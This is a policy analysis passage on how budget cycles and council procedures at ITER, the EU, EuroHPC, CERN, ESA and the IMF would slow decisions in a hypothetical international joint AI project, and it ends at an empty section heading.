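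The US share of ITER is about 9% of construction and 13% of operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). Much of that share is hardware made in the United States, so the US cost rises if those parts become more expensive. In 2005, officials estimated the US contribution at $1.1 billion. The current estimate for roughly the same share is $6.5 billion in 2023 dollars.

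Congress refused to pay the ITER contribution in the first budget it passed after the agreement took effect. President Bush had requested $160 million for fiscal 2008, and in June 2007 both appropriations committees recommended the full amount he wanted for fusion research. In December, almost three months into the fiscal year, negotiators from the two chambers wrote a final law that provided nothing for the ITER contribution and barred the Department of Energy from moving other fusion money to replace it. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) calls the decision completely unexpected in *ITER* (2008).

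The law left $10.7 million for related research. The Congressional Research Service later listed the year's ITER funding as $37 million in 2023 dollars, or about $26 million at the time, without explaining the difference. Even by the higher figure, the project received about a sixth of the request. Congress resumed larger payments the next year. Because the agreement sets shares for the whole project, the missed payment postponed American spending without reducing what the country owed.

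In June 2014, a Senate subcommittee proposed a bill that would have ordered US withdrawal from ITER and provided $75 million to pay for contracts already signed. Senators objected to the project's rising cost and to the findings of a critical management review. The House Appropriations Committee instead offered $225 million, $75 million more than President Obama had requested, and warned that his lower figure could delay construction by up to two years. The ITER agreement made no provision for leaving before 2017, so a withdrawal would have required negotiations with the six other members and possibly penalties, as Kramer (2014) reported in *Senate panel orders US withdrawal from ITER*.

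The ITER council was meeting in France that week, and its chair said the timing could not have been worse. The members then waited six months to learn the outcome. The Senate bill never reached the floor, and in December Congress provided the $150 million that Obama had requested, according to Kramer's *US will stay in ITER*. At least $125 million of it had to go to American hardware contributions.

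More recently, the President has wanted to spend less on ITER than Congress has. The Trump administration requested $77.5 million for fiscal 2026, down from $200 million the year before, and Congress provided $170.7 million. The administration requested $77.5 million again for 2027. The Office of Management and Budget's budget document describes ITER as over budget and proposes to spend the savings on domestic fusion technology.

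| Fiscal year | President's request | Decision of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $160 million | Nothing for the contribution; $10.7 million for related research |
| 2015 | $150 million | $150 million |
| 2026 | $77.5 million | $170.7 million |
| 2027 | $77.5 million | No regular bill by November 30, 2026 |

ITER's funding also changed under a continuing resolution. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution that held most energy accounts at their 2024 levels. Total fusion funding stayed at $790 million, but ITER's share fell from $240 million to $200 million while research rose by $50 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2026 Congressional Justification*.

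From 2007 to 2023, the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion in 2023 dollars to ITER, less than half of its estimated total contribution. By May 2024 it had delivered 60% of its planned hardware. ITER is far behind schedule, and its organizers now expect full operation in 2039. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delays to difficult engineering, the division of components among many partners, management problems, cost overruns and the COVID-19 pandemic, so uneven American funding is unlikely to be the main reason.

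A joint AI project would have less time than ITER to recover from a missed payment. ITER lost most of a 9% contribution for one year of a 35-year agreement. If an AI project lost a majority member's contribution for a year, it could miss the chance to start a training run, since even the longest economical runs last about nine months.

### A request for more compute

Suppose a hypothetical joint AI project asks its members for extra compute on March 15, 2026, and the US share is $1 billion. The request arrives just in time for US agencies to start planning the fiscal 2028 budget. Everyone approves it without changes, and Congress passes its regular appropriations bills after a continuing resolution of average length.

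| Date | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2026 | The responsible agency sends its budget request to OMB | 184 |
| February 1, 2027 | The President sends the budget to Congress | 323 |
| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal 2028 begins under a continuing resolution, which bars the purchase as a new start | 565 |
| January 27, 2028 | A full-year appropriation replaces the resolution | 683 |

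The money becomes available after 683 days, or more than 22 months. If the chips take half a year to arrive, the project gets them in late July 2028. If each leading model held the lead for seven weeks, the recent median, the lead would change about 14 times before Congress provided the money.

The sum would also cover a smaller share of the leading cluster's cost. If that cost keeps nearly doubling each year, it will rise by a factor of about 3.3 in 683 days. An amount that would have paid for the leading cluster in March 2026 would then pay for less than a third of the new leading cluster.

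The continuing resolution accounts for only 118 of the 683 days, so the project would have waited 565 days even if Congress had passed every bill on time. A request that arrived after the September deadline could have missed the fiscal 2028 budget and waited another year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2024) lists the length of the cycle, and its effect on investment in information technology, among the topics that Congress may want to examine.

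The President can also request a supplemental appropriation outside the regular cycle, but Congress may be slow to act even on urgent requests. In late March 2026, Congress was expecting a request of up to $200 billion, mostly for military needs arising from the Iran war, according to another issue of Steptoe's *The Topline*. In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating over money to replace munitions used in that war.

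### Funding for more than one year

With one-year money, an agency has to sign contracts before the fiscal year ends. Congress can also provide multiyear money, which an agency can commit over a set number of years, or no-year money, which remains available until the agency has used it. If a joint AI project had a no-year reserve for compute, it could order chips as soon as OMB had apportioned the money, probably even during a continuing resolution. In the example, this would save most of the 683 days. But Congress would have to fill the reserve beforehand, and the first payment would still go through the whole budget cycle.

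An advance appropriation provides money that an agency cannot use until a later fiscal year. If a law passed in 2026 included $1 billion for fiscal 2028, the project could sign contracts on October 1, 2027, even if Congress had not finished the 2028 bills. The other members would know the amount more than a year ahead. This would work well for the planned stages of a data centre, but it would not help with unforeseen needs.

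Money provided outside the annual bills made a large difference during the 2026 shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had provided some $170 billion for immigration enforcement in a 2025 tax law, and the department used this money to keep paying most immigration officers. Other employees, including airport security staff, had to rely on temporary measures by the President. More than 1,000 airport security officers quit during the shutdown, according to an airline trade group cited in the Los Angeles Times article *White House says funds to pay TSA and other Homeland Security workers* (2026).

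Money of this kind is safer than an annual appropriation, but a later Congress can still withdraw or redirect it. For fiscal 2026, Congress redirected some of the money from the 2021 infrastructure law, as Taxpayers for Common Sense reports in *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*. Some of it went to the Office of Science, which also pays for ITER. Foreign partners would be more secure once the agency had signed contracts, because committed money is harder to take back.

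An exception in a continuing resolution could let a joint AI project begin a purchase in October instead of waiting until January or later. But the White House has to request the exception in time, and Congress has to agree. The first continuing resolution the House passed for fiscal 2027, in July 2026, included none of the exceptions the White House wanted for defence programmes such as shipbuilding and munitions, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exceptions From FY '27 Continuing Resolution Limitations*. A foreign research partnership therefore cannot count on getting one.

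### Why Congress keeps annual control

Annual appropriations give Congress a regular chance to set conditions on a programme or end it. The Constitution gives Congress this power, and the Congressional Research Service explains that even the exceptions in continuing resolutions are meant to preserve it.

Members also worry that a large international commitment will take money from research at home. In 2007, the House Appropriations Committee noted that, without ITER, fusion funding would grow by only 3.8%. If delays abroad kept the Department of Energy from spending all its ITER money that year, the committee wanted the rest to go to American research. It opposed keeping the money for ITER in later years, as a no-year reserve would allow.

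The 2014 dispute gives a stronger reason for annual control. By then, the lowest official estimate of what the US could save by leaving ITER was $3.9 billion, more than three times the original estimate of the entire US contribution. Congress would have had less influence if it had paid for everything in 2006. The threat to leave may have added to the pressure for better management, although the ITER council had already begun reforms before the Senate vote.

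The same argument applies to a joint AI project, whose costs could grow faster than ITER's and whose risks could change from one model to the next. Congress could keep annual control over salaries and operations and put a limited amount into a no-year reserve for chips. Congress would no longer vote on each purchase from the reserve, but could still refuse to add money to it.

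## The EU's seven-year budget and fast-changing technology priorities

Congress decides each year what the United States will pay, but the European Union sets its main spending limits for seven years at a time. If a joint AI project took the form of an EU joint undertaking, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose, its EU money would have to fit within those limits. Its members could plan further ahead than under American rules but would find it harder to pay for anything governments had not foreseen when they set the limits.

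### The framework, the programmes and the annual budget

The Multiannual Financial Framework is the EU's long-term budget law. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves key budgetary support for Ukraine and the EU*, it sets yearly ceilings on the EU's total payments and on its commitments in each broad category of spending, called a heading. Commitments are the sums the EU may promise in contracts and grants, and payments are the sums it pays out, often years later.

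Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the budget framework to cover at least five years, so the seven-year period is a choice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the framework. In practice, national leaders then settle the main figures at their meetings, known as the European Council. The Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states vote, needs the European Parliament's consent and a unanimous vote to adopt the framework, so any one government can hold up the whole budget.

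The EU spends most of the money through programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research and the Digital Europe Programme for computing and digital skills. Each programme has its own law, which sets its purposes and its funding for the seven-year period. Parliament and the Council then agree on a budget for each year, and the ceilings leave them little room to dispute the total. For 2027 they agreed on €199.7 billion, just below the €199.9 billion the Commission had proposed, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС договори бюджет от 199,7 млрд. евро за 2027 г*.

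If governments fail to adopt a new framework in time, Article 312 extends the ceilings from the final year of the old one. That keeps the EU running, much as a continuing resolution does for US agencies. But the programme laws cover the same seven years as the framework, so Parliament and the Council would also have to extend or replace them before spending could proceed normally.

### Moving money before the seven years are over

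The easiest way to pay for a new priority is to transfer money from another budget line, which is quick but leaves less for other work. Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission can generally transfer up to 10% of a line for operational spending within the same policy area without approval. For larger transfers it needs approval from Parliament and the Council, which have six weeks to decide, or three in urgent cases. If neither acts in time, the transfer goes ahead.

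Parliament and the Council can also use a margin, the gap between a heading's ceiling and the amount they have budgeted under it. Margins have no fixed size, so little remains for a new technology if earlier budgets used up most of the room under a ceiling.

The EU has a few special reserves that it can spend above the budget ceilings. The most general is the Flexibility Instrument, which started the period with €915 million a year in 2018 prices. Parliament and the Council must agree to use it, and they did so in 2023 and 2024 for a programme to expand ammunition production. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Heading 5* (2024) puts planned security and defence spending for 2021–2027 at €16.71 billion with this money included, against a ceiling of €16.4 billion, so the reserve had added about €310 million. By comparison, the EU estimates that just one of its planned AI gigafactories,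 which are very large data centres for training AI models, would cost €3–5 billion.

For anything bigger, governments have to revise the framework itself, which again takes unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent.

### The revision of 2023–2024

The Commission proposed revising the budget on June 20, 2023, halfway through the 2021–2027 period. The proposal combined aid for Ukraine, money for migration and other needs, and a new Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP) to support digital technology, clean technology and biotechnology. The Commission requested €10 billion for STEP: €5 billion for the Innovation Fund, €3 billion for InvestEU, €1.5 billion for the European Defence Fund and €0.5 billion for Horizon Europe (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Parliament wanted to add €3 billion to STEP and €5 billion to the EU's reserves for unforeseen crises (European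 Parliamentary Research Service, 2023).

The leaders had a preliminary deal in December, but Hungary opposed the aid for Ukraine. EERA's *EU Council proposes Horizon Europe budget cut of €2.1B* (2024) reports that they agreed at a special meeting on February 1, 2024. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached an agreement six days later, and Parliament approved the package on February 27. The EU published the new laws on February 29, 254 days after the proposal. The leaders took 226 of those days to reach their deal.

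In the final package, STEP received €1.5 billion, or 15% of what the Commission had requested. All of it went to the Defence Fund, with €376 million proposed for the first year, according to EU Monitor. According to EEAS's *First time ever revision of the EU long-term budget*, the rest of STEP was mainly rules that made it easier and more attractive for member states to spend existing regional and pandemic recovery money on these technologies. The leaders decided to take €2.1 billion from Horizon Europe to help pay for other priorities, rather than give it the extra half billion. Members of Parliament regretted how little new money STEP received, according to the European Parliament's summary.

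The package totalled €64.6 billion, of which €33 billion was loans to Ukraine, €10.6 billion was moved from other programmes and €21 billion was new. Wahl's *Deal on EU Budget Increase* notes that no earlier mid-term review had led to a net increase in the ceilings. The war in Ukraine led to one, although agreement took eight months. The case for funding European technology was not strong enough to bring in much new money, even as part of the same package.

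GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index throughout those eight months. Since then, the median lead has lasted seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about five times during a revision of the same length.

Member states that want to spend more can sometimes proceed without the others. In April 2026 the Council completed a €90 billion loan to Ukraine under enhanced cooperation, a procedure that allows a group of member states to act through the EU's institutions. Twenty-four of the 27 take part, according to Libnanews' *European Council*. A similar group could start a joint AI project, but it would still need the agreement of all 27 to get more from the common budget than the ceilings allow.

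### Two new tasks for EuroHPC

The Council has twice changed the founding regulation of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing undertaking, to keep up with AI. The first change allowed EuroHPC to run AI factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with support for start-ups and researchers. The second allowed it to support AI gigafactories. The dates in the table come mainly from two Council of the EU notes, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU)2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative for start-ups* (2024) and *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), and from Parlementaire Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1732* (2024).

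| Step | AI factories | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | September 13, 2023 | February 2025 |
| Commission's proposal | January 24, 2024 | July 15, 2025 |
| Council requests Parliament's opinion | February 14, 2024 | September 4, 2025 |
| Ministers take up the text | May 23, 2024 | December 9, 2025 |
| Adoption | June 17, 2024 | January 16, 2026 |
| Entry into force | July 9, 2024 | January 20, 2026 |
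| Proposal to adoption | 145 days | 185 days |
| Announcement to entry into force | 300 days | About 11 months |

Both changes took less time than the budget revision, mostly because fewer people could block them. For a joint undertaking, the Council decides by qualified majority (a weighted majority of member states) and only has to ask for Parliament's opinion. No delegation objected to the final draft in either case. The Commission took 133 days to turn its first announcement into a proposal, nearly as long as the Council then took to adopt it.

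Waiting for Parliament took up much of the remaining time. In 2024 Parliament voted about ten weeks after the Council's request. In 2025 the Council sent its request only after the summer, 51 days after the proposal, and Parliament scheduled its vote for mid-December. Meanwhile, officials from the member states worked through the text in six meetings between July and November.

At the recent median pace, the lead on the Epoch index would change three or four times between the proposal of either law and its entry into force. While the gigafactory law was under consideration, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. These releases did not make the law obsolete, because the data centres it authorizes are not tied to particular models. Delay matters more for the size of the sites. The Commission wanted gigafactories with more than 100,000 advanced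 chips, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory. xAI's Colossus already had roughly 100,000, though the gigafactories would have newer chips.

### Where the money comes from

The EU approved the AI factories quickly, partly because they needed no new EU money. In its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), the Commission planned to redeploy money EuroHPC already had. EuroHPC chose the first seven factories in December 2024, fifteen months after the announcement, and six more by March 2025. Evertiq's *Second wave of AI factories set to drive EU-wide innovation* (2025) puts the combined national and EU investment in those six at around €485 million.

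Gigafactories are too expensive for that approach. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) caps EU funding for all of EuroHPC's work at €4.12 billion, drawn from Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme and the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds infrastructure. The EU can pay at most 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. Participating countries must at least match the EU's share, and the companies that build and run the site pay the rest.

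Countries can also use leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only if they transfer it to EuroHPC by August 31, 2026. To give them more time, the Council put the law into force one day after publication instead of the usual twenty, and officials suggested adopting it by written procedure, without a meeting. EuroHPC had planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later. It opened the call for bids on July 30, after also missing a planned date in May, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA*.

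The call provides for up to seven gigafactories in two phases. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution to each:

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four medium sites | €100 million each | €400 million each |
| Up to three large sites | €200 million each | €800 million each |
| Maximum for all seven | €1 billion | €4 billion |

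Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that only the first €1 billion is available. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 framework, which governments have not yet agreed on, so companies must decide whether to bid before they know if the EU will provide most of the money it has offered. The second phase is supposed to multiply each site's computing capacity by 2.5 to 3.

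National budgets have caused a further delay. The deadline for bids was originally November 12, 2026, but EuroHPC moved it to December 3. On November 5 it moved the deadline for medium sites again, to February 4, 2027. EuroHPC's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit the money. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, said national parliaments had to decide according to their own budget years. The deadline for large sites has since moved to December 30 to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

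Public money is one obstacle, and demand may be another. Industry experts quoted by Fakti doubt that enough European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Some companies have gone ahead without waiting for a subsidy. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, for example, is building a data centre south of Berlin. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI developer Mistral, argues that the programme should be European in scale instead of divided by country.

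If the winners sign contracts in 2027 and need the full 18 months the call allows, some gigafactories will open as late as mid-2029, more than four years after the announcement. The Council took six months of that time to change the law. A joint AI project could therefore get legal authority from the EU fairly quickly and still wait years for its data centres.

### The 2028–2034 negotiations

The Commission proposed the next framework in July 2025, at almost €2 trillion in current prices. It wants to reduce the headings from seven to four and the programmes from 52 to 16. Larger headings would let Parliament and the Council shift more money in the annual budget without changing a ceiling, and fewer programmes would let the Commission redirect more of it without a new law. A new competitiveness fund would combine much of the support for technology and industry.

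National leaders first discussed the proposal in December 2025. They agreed to work with its new structure, which an EU official described as more flexible, according to Newsit's *ΕΕ* (2025). They also set a deadline of the end of 2026, so that Parliament and the Council would have all of 2027 to pass the programme laws. In October 2026 Ireland, then chairing the Council's meetings, presented a new package. Fakti's *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal* reports that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called it "too big and too expensive".

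European Council President António Costa made another proposal on November 21. His budget of €1.58 trillion in 2025 prices, or about €1.78 trillion in current prices, was 10.2% smaller than the Commission's. It would still raise spending on competitiveness by 120% compared with 2021–2027 and give 42.4% of the total to farming, fisheries and poorer regions, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026).

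The leaders met on November 26, gave up after more than 12 hours and cancelled the second day. Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security, while Spain and Italy wanted more money for farming and regions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*. French President Emmanuel Macron called the proposed cuts a strategic mistake. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria boycotted some of Costa's small-group meetings over their format.

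The leaders plan to try again on December 17 and 18. Macron has said he could not conclude the negotiations after December 31 because of France's coming presidential election, though the Italian and Dutch prime ministers do not feel bound by that date. Between the Commission's proposal and the failed November meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic each released eight flagship models.

The dispute could also reduce the money for AI. A large majority of governments opposes cuts to farming and regional funds, so if the richer states secure a smaller overall budget, the cuts will probably have to fall on other areas, including competitiveness. STEP lost most of its money in a similar negotiation.

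Parliament and the EU's auditors have other concerns, mainly about control. Parliament has opposed merging farm and regional money into one national plan per country, partly because it would have less say over how governments spend it. Insider.gr's *Ευρωπαϊκό Συμβούλιο* reports that in June the leaders were willing to keep working on Parliament's ideas. They will eventually need Parliament's consent. The European Court of Auditors has found in its work on the pandemic recovery fund that it is hard to trace what the money bought when the EU pays countries for reaching agreed milestones. The Commission wants to use similar payments in the new national plans. These objections also apply to a joint AI project, because the more freely its managers could move money, the more its members would depend on audits to learn what they had paid for.

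### Stability against flexibility

Rigid limits are partly an advantage for a project that takes many years. Congress once withheld a year's US contribution to ITER. An opponent of an EU project would find it harder to do this in a single annual budget, because the programme law already fixes an amount for the whole period. This protection is incomplete, as the 2024 cut to Horizon Europe showed, but that cut of €2.1 billion was only about 2% of the programme's seven-year budget of €95.5 billion.

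The same stability makes it difficult to fund frontier AI, because its costs grow so fast. Governments adopted the current framework in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. If the cost of the leading chip cluster kept growing at the pace that Abecassis and colleagues forecast, it would rise about ninetyfold in seven years. Growth may well slow long before then, but governments would have to guess when and set the spending ceiling based on that guess.

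The EU's commitment also covers only its own share. For the gigafactories, national budgets have to provide at least as much public money as the EU does, and parliaments vote on most of those budgets every year. A joint AI project funded this way would have a steady EU contribution but would still have to wait for the slowest national parliament, unless the members also committed their shares for several years.

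A long commitment suits costs that members can predict, such as staff, sites and power. Chip costs are harder to predict, so the project would need room in its budget to buy more chips than planned. The EuroHPC regulation already allows the three EU programmes to add money beyond the €4.12 billion without another change in the law, provided other members match the addition. That avoids the six months of legislation, but the extra money must still fit under the ceilings. A general reserve like the Flexibility Instrument would be a poor source, because the project would have to compete for it with wars and other emergencies. Members would do better to set aside a separate sum for compute at the start of the seven years and let the project draw on it as needed.

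## How often intergovernmental councils meet and how they decide between meetings

With a reserve for compute, a joint AI project could order chips without waiting for a new budget, but its members would still have to make many other decisions together, normally in a council. Proposals for a joint project cite ITER, CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) as precedents. ITER's council meets twice a year, CERN's about five times, and ESA's more often. All three can also meet at short notice, although an early meeting helps only if governments are ready to agree.

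### Regular meetings

ITER's council holds two regular meetings a year, in June and November, though the founding agreement, as reproduced by the European Commission, lets it choose a different number. Government representatives, heads of institutes and technical experts meet for two days to review the previous six months (ITER, 2025).

CERN's rules of procedure (2023) require its Council to hold only one ordinary session a year, but the Council meets far more often. It held its 212th session in June 2023 and its 217th in June 2024, according to CERN's *Restricted and Open Council* (2024). The Council tries to fix its calendar two years ahead.

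ESA's *Convention Rules* require at least two meetings a year. The ESA Council held its 345th meeting on March 18–19, 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *Il Consiglio dell'ESA approva iniziative strategiche per potenziare le capacità spaziali europee* (2026), and its 350th on October 21–22, according to The Brussels Times' *ESA outlines 'realistic' space ambitions ahead of key funding and policy decisions*. The Council therefore met six times in about seven months.

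National delegates attend most ESA meetings, but member states make their largest funding commitments when ministers meet, about every three years. Ministers met in November 2022 and again in 2025, as ESA's *Resolution 1 CM22* (2022) had planned. The next major meeting is due in 2028. After ministers commit funding, delegates work out the details. In March 2026, for example, delegates approved Canada's participation in four programmes, four months after Canada made its largest commitment yet to ESA.

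ESA also scheduled an intermediate ministerial meeting in Rome for December 15, 2026. According to The Brussels Times, ESA expected the meeting to prepare the 2028 decisions and to allow early work within existing budgets. A joint AI project could use such a meeting to begin designing a data centre, but might still wait two years for the money to build it.

| | ITER | CERN | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
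| Minimum number of regular meetings | Two a year, unless the council decides otherwise | One a year | Two a year |
| Recent practice | Two a year | About five a year | Six from March to October 2026 |
| Papers for a regular meeting | No deadline in the founding agreement | 14 days before | 14 days before |
| Who can call an extraordinary session | The council, if a member or the director general asks | The president or five member states | The chair, alone or at the request of three member states |
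| Notice for an extraordinary session | None set in the founding agreement | 10 days, which the president can waive | Papers 10 days before |

### Papers and preparatory committees

Council members need time to read papers before deciding on them, so CERN sends out the agenda three weeks before an ordinary session and the papers two weeks before. If a decision cannot wait until the following session, staff can send the paper as late as seven days before, or later if no member state objects. A member state that wants the staff to write a paper must ask at least a month ahead.

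At ESA, a delegation must write to the director general three weeks before a meeting to add a subject to the agenda. Delegates can also add subjects on the day, but can decide on them only if all delegations agree. Once the Council has accepted or rejected a proposal, reopening it within 12 months requires the same majority as the original decision.

Committees usually examine a proposal before the council does. CERN's Finance Committee has to recommend some proposals before the Council will vote on them. If the committee declines, the Council discusses the proposal and sends it back to the management or the committee. If the committee declines again, the Council can vote anyway. The committee and the Council can meet on consecutive days, as they did on December 11 and 12, 2024, according to CERN's *Finance Committee* (2024) and CERN's *Restricted Council*. This schedule is efficient when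 the committee agrees, but otherwise the staff have almost no time to revise the proposal, and the decision may slip to the next session, about ten weeks later.

### The average wait for a meeting

Suppose that a council's meetings are T weeks apart, that its papers are due d weeks before each meeting, and that needs for a decision arise at random. If a need arises just before a deadline, it waits d weeks. If it arises just after one, it misses that meeting and waits T + d weeks for the following one. All waits between these two are equally likely, so the average is halfway between them:

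average wait = T/2 + d

The table applies the formula to invented schedules. A six-week deadline is longer than CERN's or ESA's, but it would leave time for a preparatory committee to review the paper first.

| Illustrative schedule | T (weeks) | d (weeks) | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year | 26 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 32 |
| Quarterly | 13 | 6 | 6 | 12.5 | 19 |
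| Monthly | 4.3 | 6 | 6 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Quarterly, with a shorter deadline | 13 | 2 | 2 | 8.5 | 15 |

A council that meets twice a year would save six and a half weeks on average by meeting quarterly. If it then cut the deadline for papers from six weeks to two, it would save another four. A quarterly council with the shorter deadline would be nearly as fast on average as a monthly council with the longer one, and its delegates would travel a third as often. But governments would have less time to read each paper and might ask to postpone more decisions.

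With five evenly spaced sessions a year and papers due two weeks before each, the average wait for a CERN session is about seven weeks. For ESA's meetings between March and October 2026, the average is about five weeks. For a need that only ESA's ministers could meet, the wait would average about 80 weeks, because their major meetings are three years apart.

Uneven gaps between meetings make the average wait slightly longer, because a need is more likely to arise during a long gap than a short one. ITER's gaps alternate between about 22 and 30 weeks, which adds only about two days. The formula also leaves out the time needed to write the paper, reach agreement and carry out the decision. In the earlier example of a chip offer, the average wait is 45 days only if the council accepts papers on the day it meets. If papers were due six weeks before the meeting, the wait would almost double.

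None of this applies to needs the staff can foresee. If a project plans to start a training run on October 1 and its council meets in June and November, the staff can submit the paper in time for June, and the run starts on schedule. The council then has to decide more than three months early, without knowing what the staff will learn over the summer. That matters little for an annual budget or the next building on a site. The staff cannot plan this way for a theft of model weights, a sudden offer of chips, or an alarming test result in the middle of a run.

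### Extraordinary sessions

A council can meet outside its regular schedule when unforeseen needs arise. At CERN, either the president or five member states can require an extraordinary session. The normal notice is ten days, but the president can waive it in cases of extreme urgency and can hold the meeting remotely in exceptional circumstances. ESA's chair can call a meeting without a request from any government, but ESA's rules require papers ten days ahead and have no exception for emergencies.

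ITER has a weaker arrangement. A member or the director general can request an extraordinary session, but the council itself decides whether to hold one, and the agreement does not specify how the council would make that decision between meetings. A government that wanted to avoid a subject could dispute the need for a session on it.

A council that needs ten days' notice could have met in the 27 days between OpenAI's safety finding about Astra and the model's release, but would barely have had time to meet during the company's 11-day pause that autumn. If a security alert requires a pause within the hour, even a session called without notice would be too late, so someone would need authority to act alone.

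### Written and silence procedures

Some organizations also let members decide without meeting. In a written procedure, members vote by correspondence, and in a silence procedure, a text takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline. The rules of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2021) include a written procedure for its council. The assembly of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) can vote by e-mail in extraordinary circumstances, under its usual quorum and majority requirements. Neither CERN's rules nor ESA's provide for council decisions by correspondence, and a CERN member can vote only if it is represented at a session.

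The Council of the European Union (2024) has detailed rules for both methods. It can vote in writing on an urgent matter if all its members agree to do so. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, can also order a written vote, by the same majority that the decision requires. If the Commission brought the matter to the Council, the Commission must agree too. When a decision needs only a qualified majority, one government can therefore neither stop Coreper from ordering a written vote nor block the decision in that vote.

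The Council first relaxed the conditions for Coreper temporarily, when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped its regular meetings. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2022) records that the ambassadors sent ministers a lasting change to the rules in July 2022. Without such a change, members who disagree about a decision can spend time disputing how to vote on it, even in an emergency.

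The silence procedure covers much less. The country chairing the Council starts it, and the text takes effect at the deadline unless a member objects. A single objection is enough to stop it. The Council can use the procedure for four purposes:

- replying to questions from members of the European Parliament
- appointing members of two advisory committees
- consulting other EU bodies where the treaties require it
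- carrying out the common foreign and security policy through a secure network between capitals

For the first three purposes, members normally have three working days to object. For foreign policy, the chair sets the deadline according to urgency. The first three purposes are mostly routine, and even in foreign policy the Council uses the procedure to carry out existing policy. It has no general power to make laws or approve budgets this way.

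### Lapse-of-time decisions at the International Monetary Fund

The IMF's Executive Board takes some decisions on a lapse-of-time basis, which is a form of silence procedure. Staff circulate a proposed decision with a deadline, and it passes unless a director asks for a meeting in time.

The rules are most detailed for Article IV consultations, the IMF's regular reviews of its members' economies. The managing director can propose completing one without a meeting if the director who represents the country approves. That director can also propose this within two business days after the staff paper comes out. Other directors can object until two business days before the period ends, and need not give the Board a reason.

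If an IMF director objects, the review goes to a Board meeting on a date already reserved in the cover note, so the objection cannot delay the matter indefinitely. The EU's silence procedure has no such reserved date. For a joint AI project, the IMF's version would suit decisions with a deadline better, because members would know from the start when they would meet if someone objected.

The IMF's Board cannot complete a review by staying silent if the country faces acute or significant risks, if its policies are likely to have a significant effect on its region or the world in the near term, or if anyone is discussing or expecting the use of IMF money. The Board also cannot complete two consecutive reviews of the same country this way, or go more than 24 months without discussing that country.

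Three IMF examples show how quickly lapse-of-time decisions can take effect. *Proposal to Hold Particular Meetings of the Executive Board* (2022), on virtual and hybrid meetings, gave directors two days to ask for a meeting. *Board Meeting Operations Under the New Ways of Working* (2022) gave them five days, and *2022 and 2023 Annual Meetings of the Boards of Governors* (2022), on dates and venues, gave them seven. All three concerned how the IMF organizes its own meetings. A Board committee had already endorsed the second proposal, so directors had done some of the work before the five days began.

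A joint AI project could use the same method to approve small changes to a construction schedule or the membership of a technical panel. If it copied the IMF's exclusions, it could not use silence to approve a large purchase of chips or the release of a dangerous model. It could choose weaker exclusions, but governments would then have to watch every deadline, because a ministry that missed one would be counted as consenting.

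### CERN's decisions on Russia

CERN's Council held an extraordinary session on March 8, 2022, 12 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. It suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions until further notice. CERN's current rules, which date from 2023, require ten days' notice for such a session unless the president waives it. Under those rules, the president would have had two days after the invasion to call the March 8 session without a waiver.

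The Council did not end existing cooperation in March. Russian institutes had helped build the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, and hundreds of scientists affiliated with those institutes were still working on them. At its regular session later that month, the Council added restrictions on joint events and committees. On June 17, 101 days after the extraordinary session, it declared that it intended to end its cooperation agreement with Russia when the agreement expired in 2024, but kept the option to reconsider. It confirmed the decision in December 2023, and the agreement ended on November 30, 2024.

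The agreement ended almost 33 months after the extraordinary session. The Council met regularly throughout, so a lack of meetings cannot explain the delay. Part of the delay was deliberate, because letting the agreement expire meant that CERN did not have to break it early and gave the experiments time to replace the work of Russian groups. Even after it expired, CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow.

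At the extraordinary session, members agreed on measures they could accept quickly and reverse later, but they could not settle how much scientific work they were willing to lose. The members of a joint AI project might similarly agree within days to suspend a partner's access to new models, but need much longer to remove that partner's staff and equipment from a shared data centre.

### ITER's revised baseline

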